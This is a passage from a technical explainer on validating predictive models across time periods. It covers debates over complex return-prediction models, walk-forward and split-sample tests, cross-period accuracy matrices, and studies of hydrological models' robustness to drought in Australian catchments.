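The regime-switching model's score of −0.441 in 1990 illustrates how estimation variance can hurt predictions. With two states and 129 predictors, the model had to estimate about 260 coefficients from fewer than 800 days of data, with no penalty to keep them small. Capponi and colleagues also give the short record as a possible reason for the poor result.

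### From forecasts to portfolios

To measure the financial value of the forecasts, Capponi and colleagues built portfolios that balanced predicted returns against risk. The average monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.33 for the adaptive method and 0.30 for the best fixed window. In the three recessions it was 0.19, 0.57 and 0.24, compared with 0.15, 0.56 and 0.22 for the best fixed window in each. They also tested a simpler strategy of betting the same amount for or against each industry, depending on the sign of the forecast. Its Sharpe ratio was 0.359 with the adaptive method and between 0.351 and 0.354 with the fixed windows, so adaptation added very little. During the financial crisis, the 128-month window did slightly better than the adaptive method, at 0.223 against 0.215.

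The profits are close to what they would be if trading were free, because Capponi and colleagues charge only 0.04% divided by 252, the number of trading days in a year, on each unit of turnover. The first strategy's turnover was about 12 times the size of the portfolio each month, so its costs came to about 0.002% a month. At the full 0.04%, they would be about 0.48% a month. The higher costs would reduce every method's profits but would not favour the fixed windows, which traded slightly more than the adaptive method.

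The R² values may also be too high. Fifteen of the predictors are monthly figures, including the returns on ten portfolios, and the researchers assigned each figure to every trading day of the same month. Unless they first lagged these figures by a month, a forecast made early in the month used returns from later in it, although they describe their results as strictly out-of-sample. All the methods used the same predictors, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the R² values themselves.

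### The "virtue of complexity"

Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, by contrast, argue in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024) that simple models greatly understate how predictable returns are, and that forecasts generally improve as parameters are added, even when parameters far outnumber observations. In *The Virtue of Complexity Everywhere*, they report the same pattern for American and international shares, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates.

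Their most striking model forecasts the American stock market from only 12 months of data. It turns 15 variables, 14 of them from Welch and Goyal's collection, into 12,000 features, each the sine or cosine of a randomly weighted sum of the variables. With 12,000 coefficients and only 12 returns, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

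This preference for small coefficients explains how extra parameters can make a forecast steadier. Suppose the only training record has an outcome of 1 and a feature equal to 0.1. A model with this one feature needs a coefficient of 10 to fit the record exactly, so it predicts 10 for a new case where the feature equals 1. Now add a second feature that equals 1 in both cases. The smallest coefficients that fit the record exactly are about 0.1 and 0.99, and the prediction for the new case falls to about 1.09.

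The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of complexity. Kelly and Malamud (2025) distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, and the bound of Capponi and colleagues allows for the same distinction. Even a kernel model with infinitely many features can have an estimation variance of only about (log n)/n if a few patterns in the features account for nearly all their variation. Such a model may need little more history than a small linear one.

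The theory behind the virtue of complexity assumes that the relation between predictors and returns does not change, and it applies as the numbers of parameters and observations both grow very large. Under those assumptions there is no drift bias, and a better approximation of the true relation can reduce error by more than the added variance increases it. The kernel model's lower error in the first two rows of the earlier table is an example. Capponi and colleagues point out that Kelly and Malamud themselves say robustness to structural breaks needs further research.

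According to *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025), the benefits of adding features disappear in Kelly and colleagues' data beyond about 50 features per observation. For a 12-month window, that is 600 features, far fewer than 12,000.

### What a model can learn from 12 months

*Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans* (Brown, 2025) reports that at least six papers had challenged these findings by August 2025. Of these, *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) is the most relevant to the choice of window. It shows that when a model has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in the training window, with the most weight on months whose predictors resemble today's.

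Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the most similar months within a 12-month window are usually the latest ones. The forecast is then high when recent returns were high, which amounts to a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months differ from the current one, so the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller positions. Nagel concludes that the model produces this strategy whether or not it is profitable, and that the strategy happened to be profitable in the historical data.

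He tested this in several ways. One was to compare the complex model with a simple rule that averages the last 12 returns, gives older returns steadily less weight, and bets less when the predictors are volatile. The rule's information ratio, which is the average return not explained by the market divided by the volatility of that return, was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the complex model. After he accounted for this rule, the complex model's excess return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

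That comparison is not fully independent evidence, because Nagel designed the rule to imitate the complex model and tested it on the same record. His experiment with artificial returns is more convincing. He altered the data so that low returns tended to follow high ones. A model that learned from its training data should have traded against momentum, but this one kept trading on it and lost money. In another test, he removed most of the predictive information from the 15 variables while preserving their persistence and volatility. The strategy earned nearly the same excess returns as before.

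Nagel also found the momentum pattern with windows of 60 and 120 months. Almost all the gains came before 1980, so the strategy's average over nine decades mostly reflects its success in the earlier ones.

Other critics questioned how Kelly and colleagues measured performance. As Nagel recounts, Berk objected that the published Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 random sets of features, which no investor could have earned. Buncic found that averaging the forecasts from these sets before measuring performance removes the advantage of complexity. Kelly and Malamud replied that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. This is a reasonable answer to Buncic, but it does not affect Nagel's results, because the order of averaging makes little difference with thousands of features.

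Buncic also objected that the model has no intercept, the constant that lets a regression forecast a typical return when the predictors carry no information. The seminar slides *Virtue of Complexity* (2025) summarise the reply that Kelly and colleagues left it out to keep the model from simply learning momentum. If Nagel is right, the model with a 12-month window simply learned momentum anyway.

Kelly and Malamud maintain that the criticisms have little bearing on the original theory or findings. But they also discuss "limits to learning", the idea that a finite sample may not reveal all the predictability that exists. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) develops this idea by using models with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on the true predictability. A model may therefore forecast poorly because it had too little data to learn a real relation. Nagel similarly argues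 that even several decades of monthly returns may be too few to learn a complicated relation. With several decades of data, the same method could at least search for earlier periods that resembled the present, which it cannot do with 12 months.

Estimation variance depends on the number of records, not the number of years, so a complex model can sometimes be trained on more records without using older ones. Capponi and colleagues trained on daily instead of monthly returns, and Nagel suggests that models of many individual stocks may work with shorter windows than models of the whole market. However, the extra records help less than the same number of independent records would, because stocks tend to rise and fall together.

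## How can a predictor be tested across eras?

The design of a test affects which training window, weights or model family performs best. A good test matches how people will use the model, including how far ahead it must predict and how much conditions may have changed by then.

### What a random split measures

Shuffling a long dataset before splitting it gives almost every test record close neighbours in the training data. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which models predict a Canadian Coast Guard ship's fuel use from sensor readings taken every second. If a random 80% of the readings go into training, there is a 96% chance that they include the reading just before or just after any given test reading, so a model can score well by filling in the tiny gaps between training readings.

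The study tested six models on a random split and on a chronological one, which trains on the earliest 80% of the readings. On the random split, every model did about as well on the test data as on the training data, and the models that combine many decision trees ranked above the others. On the chronological split, those models did far worse on the test data than on the training data and ranked below the others. A random split can therefore overstate a model's accuracy and lead an analyst to choose the wrong one. The researchers also drew ten more random splits, but these could not reveal the problem because each one again put neighbouring readings in both the training and test data.

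A random split can overstate how well a model will perform on later data, by an amount that varies with the test date. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares three models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement. Their AUC was about 0.014 higher on a random split than on the first day after training ended. When training ended on a different date, the two scores differed by less than 0.001. An analyst therefore cannot correct a random-split score by subtracting a fixed amount.

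### A single later holdout

The simplest test is to choose a cutoff date, fit and tune the model on data from before it, and score the model once on data from after it. The score shows how well a model built on that date would have done afterwards. Wild-Time uses this design for its yearbook portraits, with a cutoff at 1970.

Testing with a single cutoff produces only one result, which may depend on the date chosen. In the advertising study, the random split's advantage in AUC ranged from −0.004 to +0.016 over just four test days. Over decades, one holdout period might contain a war or a boom that no other period resembles.

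Holding out the latest data also deprives the model of the records most like the present. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that models generally did worse when the latest part of the training data was held out for tuning than when a random subset was. The paper investigates two possible reasons, that the training data end earlier and that the held-out period is a poor guide to later ones. Even if a random split produces a better model, its score is not necessarily a good estimate of future accuracy. After a test, an analyst can refit the model to the whole record, although the refitted model is not quite the one they tested.

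### Walk-forward testing

A walk-forward test repeats the later holdout at many cutoffs. The analyst fits the model to data up to one date, scores it on the next stretch of time, moves the date forward and starts again. For a record from 1970 to 2019, the steps could be:

| Test years | Training years, rolling window | Training years, expanding window |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1999 | 1970–1989 | 1970–1989 |
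| 2000–2009 | 1980–1999 | 1970–1999 |
| 2010–2019 | 1990–2009 | 1970–2009 |

This design measures how well a whole routine, including the refitting, would have worked if someone had followed it from the start. Welch and Goyal's out-of-sample test of stock-market forecasts used an annual version of this design with an expanding window.

The analyst has to repeat every step at every cutoff, including the choice of inputs and settings. Otherwise later data can influence earlier forecasts, which is how one of Welch and Goyal's variables came to look useful.

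The time between refits in the test should also match the planned use. If the analyst refits every year, no forecast comes from a model more than a year old, so the score is weak evidence of how well a model will predict if it runs unchanged for a decade.

With an expanding window, later models train on more data, so their scores may improve even if later eras are no easier to predict. A rolling window keeps the amount of training data roughly constant. Running both versions on the same test years shows whether the older data helped.

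### Outcomes that take time to arrive

When an outcome takes months or years to complete, splitting records by date can still let future information into the training set. Suppose an analyst forecasts share returns over the next 12 months, and makes the first test forecast at the end of December 2009. Its outcome covers January to December 2010. A training record from the end of November 2009 has an outcome that covers December 2009 to November 2010. The analyst could not have known that training outcome when making the forecast, and it shares 11 months with the test outcome.

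The last usable training record dates from the end of December 2008, because its outcome was complete when 2009 ended. The analyst must therefore drop the 11 monthly records from January to November 2009. In general, the gap between the training and test records must be long enough for every training outcome to be complete before the first test forecast.

Slow outcomes can also distort which records enter the test. *Early Risk Stratification of Dosing Errors in Clinical Trials Using Machine Learning* (2026) uses data only from trials that have ended. Its researchers considered splitting the trials by start date, but the most recent group contained too many short trials with few participants, because longer trials that began at the same time were still running. They split the trials by end date instead, which made the groups more alike.

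But sorting trials by end date can put information from the future into the training data. If one trial ran from 2010 to 2018 and another from 2012 to 2016, the shorter trial goes into the training set and the longer one into the test set. Nobody knew the shorter trial's outcome in 2010, when a prediction about the longer one would have been most useful. A stricter test would train the model only on trials that had ended by a given date and score it on all trials that started after that date, but the researchers would have to wait for the longest ones to finish.

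### Leaving out one era at a time

An analyst who has few eras and doesn't want to use some of them only for training can leave out one era, fit the model to all the others, score it on the omitted one, and repeat until every era has a score. This tests consistency, meaning whether a relation that holds in the other eras also holds in the omitted one. Each fit uses most of the record, and a single bad score can identify an era in which the relation was different.

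The scores do not estimate forecast error, because the model uses later data to predict earlier eras. Suppose the average of some quantity is 1 in the first decade and rises by 1 each decade, and the model predicts the average of its training data. If the analyst has five decades of data and leaves out the third, the other four average 3 and the error is zero. Leaving out each decade in turn gives an average error of 1.5. A forecast for the sixth decade would use all five and predict 3, but the true value would be 6. The error of 3 is twice the average error in the test.

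When outcomes take a long time to unfold, the training data needs a gap on both sides of the era held out for testing. Outcomes for records from just before the test era can extend into it, and outcomes for the last records in the test era can overlap with those of later training records.

### Testing under contrasting conditions

None of these designs guarantees that the test period differs from the training period in the way that matters. A water company that expects a drier climate learns little from a model that was fitted in average years and did well in other average years. Klemeš (1986), in *Operational testing of hydrological simulation models*, proposed matching the difficulty of the test to that of the task. Nicolle, Andréassian and colleagues (2021), in *Technical note*, list the four levels of the scheme:

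- fit the model in one period and score it in another
- fit it on one river and score it on a neighbouring river
- fit it in one kind of period and score it in a contrasting kind
- change both the river and the kind of period.

The third level is the differential split-sample test. The analyst picks a condition that is likely to change, such as rainfall, and finds a wet period and a dry one in the record. If the future may be drier, the important test is to fit the model in the wet period and score it in the dry one. The reverse test shows whether the model also works when conditions become wetter. Klemeš considered complete success necessary but not sufficient to show that a model is adequate.

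*Combining split-sample testing and hidden Markov modelling* (Guilpart, Espanmanesh and colleagues, 2021) points out a limit on finding contrasting periods with the usual statistical tests for a change, which divide a record only once, into a before and an after. The paper instead uses a hidden Markov model, which assigns each year to one of a few states, such as dry, normal or wet, based on that year's river flow and how often each state tends to follow another. It applies the model to the Senegal River's record from 1940 to 1998, which includes a wet episode from the 1950s to the 1970s and a dry one afterwards. With several spells of each kind, an analyst can check whether a failure recurs whenever conditions change in the same way.

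Guilpart and colleagues sorted the years by river flow, the outcome, rather than by rainfall, an input. A change in land use that reduced the flow could therefore look like a dry spell. They consider this unlikely here because people had changed the land very little in the areas that supply most of the water.

### Every pair of periods: 216 Australian catchments

Coron, Andréassian and colleagues (2012), in *Crash testing hydrological models in contrasted climate conditions*, identify two weaknesses of the differential test. Analysts have to know in advance which condition matters, and most records offer only two or three contrasting periods. With so few tests, it is hard to separate the effect of the climate from everything else that changed. Their generalised split-sample test runs all the possible tests first and looks for patterns afterwards:

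1. Slide a window of fixed length along the record, one year at a time.
2. Fit the model separately at each position of the window.
3. Score each fitted model in every window that shares no year with its own.
4. Compare the scores with the change in rainfall, temperature or any other condition between the two periods.

An 18-year record has 14 five-year windows, which form 90 pairs of non-overlapping training and test windows. Half of these pairs test the model on years before its training window, so the design measures how well a model transfers between conditions as well as how well it forecasts.

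Coron and colleagues applied the test to 216 catchments (areas that drain into a river above a given point) in south-east Australia. Most of the daily records ran from 1974 to 2006. They chose this region because its climate varies widely. In most catchments the 1980s were wetter than average and the end of the record was much drier. Average rainfall over ten years mostly stayed within 10% of the long-term average, but river flow could differ from its own average by up to 50%. With ten-year windows, each catchment had 125 tests on average and at most 156.

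The three models, GR4J, MORDOR6 and SIMHYD, represent a catchment as a few connected stores of water and have four, six and seven adjustable parameters. Coron and colleagues measured error by combining the typical error in daily flow (after taking square roots, so that floods would not dominate) with the error in total volume. They then compared each transferred model with one fitted to the test period itself. If L(i, j) is the error in period j of a model fitted to period i, the relative excess loss is

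L(i, j) / L(j, j) − 1.

A value of 0.2 means that using a model from another period raised the error by 20%. The table gives approximate typical values.

| Model | Excess error, similar rainfall | Excess error, fitted in a period 15% wetter |
|---|---|---|
| GR4J | 18% | 30% |
| MORDOR6 | 18% | 40% |
| SIMHYD | 20% | 30% |

Moving a model to another decade therefore made it less accurate even when average rainfall stayed the same. An analyst who had run only the wet-to-dry test might have blamed the whole 30% or 40% on the change in rainfall. Part of the 18–20% arises because Coron and colleagues scored the comparison model on the same years they had fitted it to, which gave it an advantage.

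Errors increased less when models fitted in dry years were used in wet ones. Differences in temperature or potential evaporation (how much water would evaporate if the supply were unlimited) had no comparable effect on the overall error.

Models fitted in wetter periods also consistently overestimated the flow in drier ones, and models fitted in drier periods underestimated it in wetter ones. When average rainfall differed between periods by 10–20% and potential evaporation by 1–2%, the predicted total volume was typically wrong by about 20%. A water manager who used a model fitted in wet years to plan for drought would therefore expect too much water, which is the more dangerous error.

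These averages hide large differences between rivers. On the Rose River, the loss was about the same whatever the change in rainfall. On Pranjip Creek, the simulations fell almost exactly in order of how wet their fitting periods had been. Coron and colleagues could not explain what made a catchment vulnerable, although the largest errors occurred where little of the rainfall reached the river.

The number of tests also overstates the amount of evidence. Neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years, and the record covers only three separate decades. Because the wet years mostly came first, most of the wet-to-dry tests also used earlier years to predict later ones. Changes in land use or measuring equipment could therefore have added to the errors, as Coron and colleagues acknowledge.

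### A test that needs no refitting

The all-pairs test requires dozens of fits per river, which is impractical for a model that experts adjust by hand. Nicolle and colleagues developed the Robustness Assessment Test for such cases. The analyst runs the model once over at least 20 years, calculates its relative error in each year's total flow, and checks whether these errors are correlated with the year's temperature, rainfall or humidity. A model that overestimates flow mainly in dry years, for example, is likely to do badly in a drier climate.

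On 21 French catchments, GR4J's errors varied with the climate in much the same way under this test as under the all-pairs test. The errors correlated significantly with at least one of the three climate variables in 15 catchments. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, since each catchment was tested on all three variables.

A weakness of the test is that the model has usually been fitted to the same years. Nicolle and colleagues therefore refitted GR4J with each year left out in turn. With 47 years of data, this hardly changed the yearly errors, but the two methods gave increasingly different results as the record became shorter, so they recommend using at least 20 years. GR4J has only four parameters, however. A much more flexible model could fit the peculiarities of every year and pass the test without being reliable in a new climate.

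Santos, Andréassian and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of robustness of hydrological models*, applied the test to 352 catchments in Denmark, France and Sweden. GR6J, a relative of GR4J, failed in 28% of them for temperature, 16% for rainfall and 18% for humidity, whereas chance would produce failures in about 5% for each. The temperature result is the hardest to interpret because temperatures have risen over the decades, so a new reservoir or a gradual change in the instruments could produce the same correlation. In Sweden, a second model failed about as often as GR6J but mostly in different catchments. This suggests that faulty records are not the only cause, since they would tend to make both models fail in the same catchments.

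### Reading a cross-period matrix

A cross-period matrix records how well models trained on each period predict every period. In the invented example below, an analyst trained a separate model on each of four decades and tested every model on all four. The entries are accuracy in percent, and each model's score for its own decade comes from held-out records. The spread is the difference between a model's best and worst scores.

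| Trained on | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 2010s | Mean | Worst era | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 90 | 85 | 72 | 76 | 80.75 | 72 | 18 |
| 1990s | 86 | 90 | 77 | 80 | **83.25** | 77 | 13 |
| 2000s | 80 | 86 | 80 | 86 | 83.00 | **80** | **6** |
| 2010s | 74 | 82 | 76 | 90 | 80.50 | 74 | 16 |

Each row shows one model's scores across the decades. Scores to the right of the model's own decade are forecasts, and scores to the left are tests on the past. The model from the 1990s has the highest mean score, but the one from the 2000s has the highest minimum score and the smallest spread. A small spread is useful only if the scores are also high, since a model that always guessed would have almost no spread.

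Some researchers, such as Holzinger and Colletti, instead train each model on all the data up to a given date. The scores to the left then show how well the model still handles periods it trained on. Later models also have more training data, so differences between rows reflect both the date and the amount of data.

To calculate the loss per year between training and test data, the analyst compares models on the same test decade. In the 2010s, the model from that decade scores 90, and the models trained 10, 20 and 30 years earlier score 4, 10 and 14 points less. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) fits a straight line to such losses for each test period and averages the slopes. It counts losses from older training data as negative and losses from newer data as positive, so that one line can fit both. For the 2000s,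 the signed losses are −8, −3, 0 and 4, and the slope is 0.39 points per year. The slopes for the other three decades are 0.54, 0.43 and 0.48, so the average loss is 0.46 points per year.

Luu and colleagues used this measure on eight language tasks, with equal amounts of training data for each period within a task. They scored the seven classification tasks by F1, which reaches 100 when a classifier misses no cases and raises no false alarms. Models that identified a politician's party from a tweet lost 7.7 points per year, while models that predicted the star rating of a Yelp review lost 0.3.

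An analyst who calculates only the yearly slope in a model's accuracy can miss signs of a regime that returns. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found that language models lost accuracy roughly linearly from year to year. But its month-by-month matrix of results for news text had stripes 12 months apart, because models also did relatively well on the same month in other years.

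### Has the model aged, or has the era become harder?

In the invented matrix, the accuracy of the model from the 1980s falls from 90% in its own decade to 72% in the 2000s, then recovers to 76%. It might seem that the model failed suddenly and then improved. But even the model trained on the 2000s scores only 80% in that decade, so its records must be harder to classify. Of the 18 points lost, 10 come from the harder era and 8 from the model's age. Measured against the model trained on each test decade, the older model's loss grows steadily:

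| Test decade | Model from the 1980s | Model from the test decade | Points lost | Relative excess error | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 85 | 90 | 5 | 50% | 94% |
| 2000s | 72 | 80 | 8 | 40% | 90% |
| 2010s | 76 | 90 | 14 | 140% | 84% |

The relative excess error comes from Coron and colleagues' formula, with error equal to 100 minus accuracy. It makes the model look slightly better in the 2000s than in the 1990s because the model loses the same number of accuracy points in both decades, but the unavoidable error is larger in the 2000s. An analyst should therefore report the points lost as well as the ratio.

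The last column is the basis of the Temporal Adaptation Score, which Iovine and colleagues proposed in 2026. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy in period τ of a model trained in period t, the score over the next n periods is

[A(t, t+1) + … + A(t, t+n)] / [A(t+1, t+1) + … + A(t+n, t+n)].

For the model from the 1980s, this is (85 + 72 + 76) / (90 + 80 + 90), or about 90%. When an older model beats the one trained on the test period, Iovine and colleagues set the ratio to 1. This keeps the score easy to read, but it hides cases where the newer model was a poor benchmark, perhaps because its period had few records.

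Iovine and colleagues tested several training methods on the yearbook portraits. Around 1970, one method's accuracy fell from about 99% on portraits from its training period to 77% on later ones, while its Temporal Adaptation Score stayed close to 90%. This implies that models trained by the same method on the later portraits were about 86% accurate. If so, harder portraits accounted for about 13 of the 22 points lost, and the age of the model for the other 9. They conclude that the drop was largely due to the difficulty of the data.

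The loss from ageing looks larger when measured against guessing. The older model beat guessing by 27 points and the newer ones beat it by 36, so the older model had only three-quarters of the newer models' advantage.

Their results for standard training also point to a different explanation. The lowest Temporal Adaptation Score for standard training was 73%, although its accuracy on later portraits never fell below 70%. At that low point, models trained on the later portraits must have been at least 96% accurate, so the portraits were easy to classify and the older model was out of date. If this was also true around 1970, the 86% reflects a weakness in the other method's newer models rather than a change in the portraits. A model trained on the test era is a good measure of that era's difficulty only if its accuracy is close to the best that any model could achieve.

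## Can one fixed model do well in every era?

When a model fitted to one era does badly in another, perhaps no model in the same family could do well in both, or perhaps one could but the fitting method did not find it. A cross-period matrix cannot show which is true, because it contains only the best-fitting model for each period. The analyst also has to examine models that lie between these best fits.

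### Two eras and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single adjustable number θ, and its expected loss is (θ − 1)² in era A and 4(θ − 3)² in era B. The best value of θ is 1 in era A and 3 in era B, and missing the best value by a given amount raises the loss four times as much in era B.

Values below 1 or above 3 are poor choices, because moving to the nearer of those two limits would reduce the loss in both eras. The values from 1 to 3 make up the Pareto front, which is the set of models for which any change that reduces the loss in one era increases it in another.

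| Choice | θ | Loss in era A | Loss in era B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in era A | 1 | **0** | 16 | 8 |
| Lowest worst-era loss | 7/3 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| Both eras pooled equally | 2.6 | 2.56 | 0.64 | **1.60** |
| Best in era B | 3 | 4 | **0** | 2 |

Each local model has zero loss in its own era and a loss of 16 or 4 in the other. Pooling gives the lowest average loss, but leaves era A with four times the loss of era B. Compared with pooling, minimising the worst-era loss lowers the loss in era A by 0.78 and raises it in era B by 1.14. All four choices are on the Pareto front, so they cannot be ranked by their losses alone. The user has to add a preference, as Jawad, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Model Performance by Adapting the KGE Metric*.

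Some points on the front are still poor compromises. Moving θ from 1 to 1.2 adds only 0.04 to the loss in era A but cuts the loss in era B by 3.04. A smooth loss is nearly flat around its minimum, so a small step away from one era's optimum raises the loss there only slightly and may lower it much more in another era.

The pooled choice also shifts towards whichever era has more records, as it did when a smart meter added readings to the household example. The worst-era choice stays at 7/3 because it depends only on each era's average loss. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) reports a similar pattern in simulations. As one kind of group became more common in the data, the pooled estimate did much worse in its worst group, while three alternatives were less affected.

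### Training for the worst era

Machine-learning researchers call the worst-case approach distributionally robust optimisation. To apply it, an analyst can repeatedly raise the weight of the era with the highest loss and refit the model to the weighted records. In the example, equal weights give θ = 2.6 and a higher loss in era A, so the weight of era A rises. The process settles at θ = 7/3, where era A counts twice as much as era B.

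This choice protects against a change in the mix of known conditions, but not against new ones. If the next era is a mixture of A and B, the expected loss at θ = 7/3 is 1.78 whatever the proportions, whereas the pooled model's could be anything from 0.64 to 2.56. If the best value moved to 5 and errors were penalized as heavily as in era B, the worst-era model's loss would be 28.4, compared with 16 for the model fitted to era B.

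Reweighting can fail in very flexible neural networks. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, explain that a network that can fit every training record perfectly has almost no training loss even in its worst group, and does poorly in some groups only on new data. Combining worst-group training with a stronger penalty on large weights, or with stopping training early, raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. The groups were predefined categories of examples rather than time periods, so this is only indirect evidence about eras.

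Regret is a model's loss relative to the best model for the same era. Measuring it keeps a noisy era, such as the one with the faulty electricity meter, from dominating the maximum across eras. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) proposes training for the lowest worst-case regret, but also gives an example in which this method selects the less sensible model. The table adapts that example to two eras.

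| Model | Loss in era 1 | Loss in era 2 | Worst loss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | **0.50** |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

Model 2 has the lowest worst-case regret, although model 3 is only 0.01 worse in era 1 and 0.50 better in era 2. Any rule based only on the largest number can lead to this kind of mistake, so an analyst should check the losses in every era before accepting the selected model.

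Calculating regret means fitting an extra model to each era, but the computation is manageable. With the method in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023), the number of training steps needed for a given precision grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of distributions (here, eras), so going from 10 eras to 100 would only about double the number of steps.

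The need for data is harder to avoid. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study a favourable case in which a single classifier is the best possible in all k distributions, although some labels are wrong. They prove that, in the worst case, getting within ε of the lowest possible error in every distribution takes at least about

d/ε + k × min(1/ε², d/ε)

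records, where d measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The first term is the cost of learning the shared rule, and the second is the cost of making sure that it works in each distribution.

Suppose there are 50 eras and the target is within one percentage point, so ε = 0.01. Ignoring constants, distinguishing an error rate of 25% from one of 26% takes about 10,000 records per era. A flexible family with d = 1,000 requires 600,000 records in total, compared with 5 million for learning each era separately. For a simple family with d = 10, learning each era separately takes only 1,000 records per era, and sharing data between eras saves nothing. The bound applies even when the analyst can use a different classifier in each era, so one fixed classifier cannot require less data. A long history of short eras may therefore contain too little data to show that any model does well in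 all of them.

### River models that could handle both climates

Fowler, Peel and colleagues (2016), in *Simulating runoff under changing climatic conditions*, traced the Pareto front for real rivers. They wanted to know whether river models did badly in droughts because of their equations or because of how hydrologists fitted them. They tested five models, each with four to thirteen adjustable parameters, in 86 catchments in southern and eastern Australia. In each catchment, the dry period was the seven consecutive years with the lowest river flow, and the non-dry period was the rest of the record. Flow was typically 55% lower in the dry period.

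They measured performance by the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE), which combines errors in the average flow, its variability and its timing. A perfect simulation scores 1. They first ran the differential split-sample test, fitting each model to the non-dry years and scoring it in the dry ones. They then used a search algorithm to look for the full range of parameter sets for which neither the non-dry score nor the dry score could be raised without lowering the other.

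| KGE required in both periods | Failures under the standard test, out of 430 | Failures where a suitable parameter set existed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 282 | 155 (55%) |
| 0.8 | 347 | 120 (35%) |

On the Rocky River in South Australia, for example, the IHACRES model fitted to the non-dry years scored 0.835 in those years but 0.581 in the dry years. Fitted to the dry years, it scored 0.833 in those years and 0.621 in the others. Yet several parameter sets on the Pareto front scored above 0.8 in both periods. Using one of these instead of the set fitted to the non-dry years would have lowered the non-dry score by less than 0.035 and raised the dry-year score by more than 0.2.

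Ordinary fitting missed these sets because it maximized the score in the non-dry years, even when a small gain there meant a large loss in a drought. Many of the fronts were shaped like an upside-down L, so the best compromise was at the corner, but the fitted model was far along one arm.

Common scores also give little weight to dry years. Suppose the flow is 100 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. A 10% error in the wet year adds 100 to the squared error, while predicting twice the true flow in the dry year adds only 25. Fowler and colleagues note that large flows also dominate the KGE, even though it is not a plain squared error.

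Jawad and colleagues propose a score that reduces this imbalance. It compares simulated and observed averages over short stretches, such as a month, instead of only over the whole record. One part of the score uses the relative error in these averages, so simulating twice the dry year's flow would count 100 times as much as the 10% error in the wet year. In 15 American catchments, models trained with this score reproduced both wet and dry years better. But the researchers deliberately put both kinds of year in the training and test data, so the experiment does not show that the models would work in a climate missing from the training data.

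The standard test can also hide an improvement to a model. On the Rocky River, GR4J and a version modified for long dry spells had similar scores at the two ends of their fronts, so the test would have shown almost no benefit from the changes. Between the ends, the modified version offered better compromises, although neither version achieved good values for both scores at once.

A water manager could not use this search to find the robust parameter sets before a drought, because it requires river flows from the drought. Fowler and colleagues did not test the chosen sets on a separate period, and they state that their analysis shows what the models can reproduce, not what they can forecast. A parameter set can also have a good KGE despite long runs of error. On the Harvey River, one set that did well in both periods still overestimated or underestimated the flow for a decade at a time.

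Better fitting cannot fix every model. In 12 of the 86 catchments, none of the five models had a parameter set that reached 0.7 in both periods, and in 30 none reached 0.8. These catchments tended to be drier and flatter, with larger falls in flow. Bad data may explain some of the failures, but this pattern suggests that the models also lack some process that matters in such places.

### Adding the drought to the training data

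An obvious remedy is to include a drought in the training data. Trotter, Saft and colleagues (2021) tried this in *“Naïve” inclusion of diverse climates in calibration is not sufficient*, using 155 catchments in the state of Victoria affected by the Millennium Drought (about 1997 to 2009). They fitted each of five models to the years before the drought, to those years plus the drought, and to the drought alone, then scored all three versions during the drought.

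When the drought was left out of training, the models' median KGE ranged from 0.17 to 0.63. Adding it raised the median KGE by an average of 0.012, which closed 1.9% of the gap to the models fitted to the drought alone. The improvement was not statistically significant for any model. The gain is strikingly small given that the drought made up an average of 29% of the enlarged training period and the researchers scored the models on drought years they had trained on.

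Adding the drought also did little to improve predictions for the decade after it. It closed 3.2% of the corresponding gap on average, and two of the five models got worse. When the researchers added the later decade as well, four of the models closed 28% to 34% of the gap, but their errors in total flow did not improve significantly.

Trotter and colleagues suggest two explanations, one of which is that the dry years had too little influence on the fit. The two-era example shows how strong this effect can be. If era B supplied 29% of the records, pooling would give θ = 2.24 and cut the loss in era B from 16 to 2.3. If each error in era B then counted for only a hundredth as much, θ would be 1.03 and the loss in era B would be 15.5, so adding the data would reduce that loss by only about 3%.

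But Trotter and colleagues had tried to keep dry years from counting too little. Half of their fitting score used the fifth root of the flow, which turns flows of 100 and 5 into about 2.5 and 1.4, so low flows counted for much more than usual. They also penalised errors in the total flow, although a model could avoid that penalty by overestimating flow in the drought and underestimating it in other years. Low weight on dry years is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

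The other explanation is that the models could not represent both regimes. Earlier research had found that in two-thirds of these catchments, the same rain produced less river flow during the drought than before it, and that only half of those catchments had recovered ten years after the drought ended. *Symptoms of performance degradation during multi-annual drought*, which also used five models in 155 Australian catchments, found that the models did worse by most measures during the drought and overestimated the flow.

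The two sets of results are compatible. Scoring the model separately on each climate during fitting makes a good compromise easier to find than pooling the data does, provided one exists. If none exists, the model needs different equations or more information.

### When the model can read the conditions

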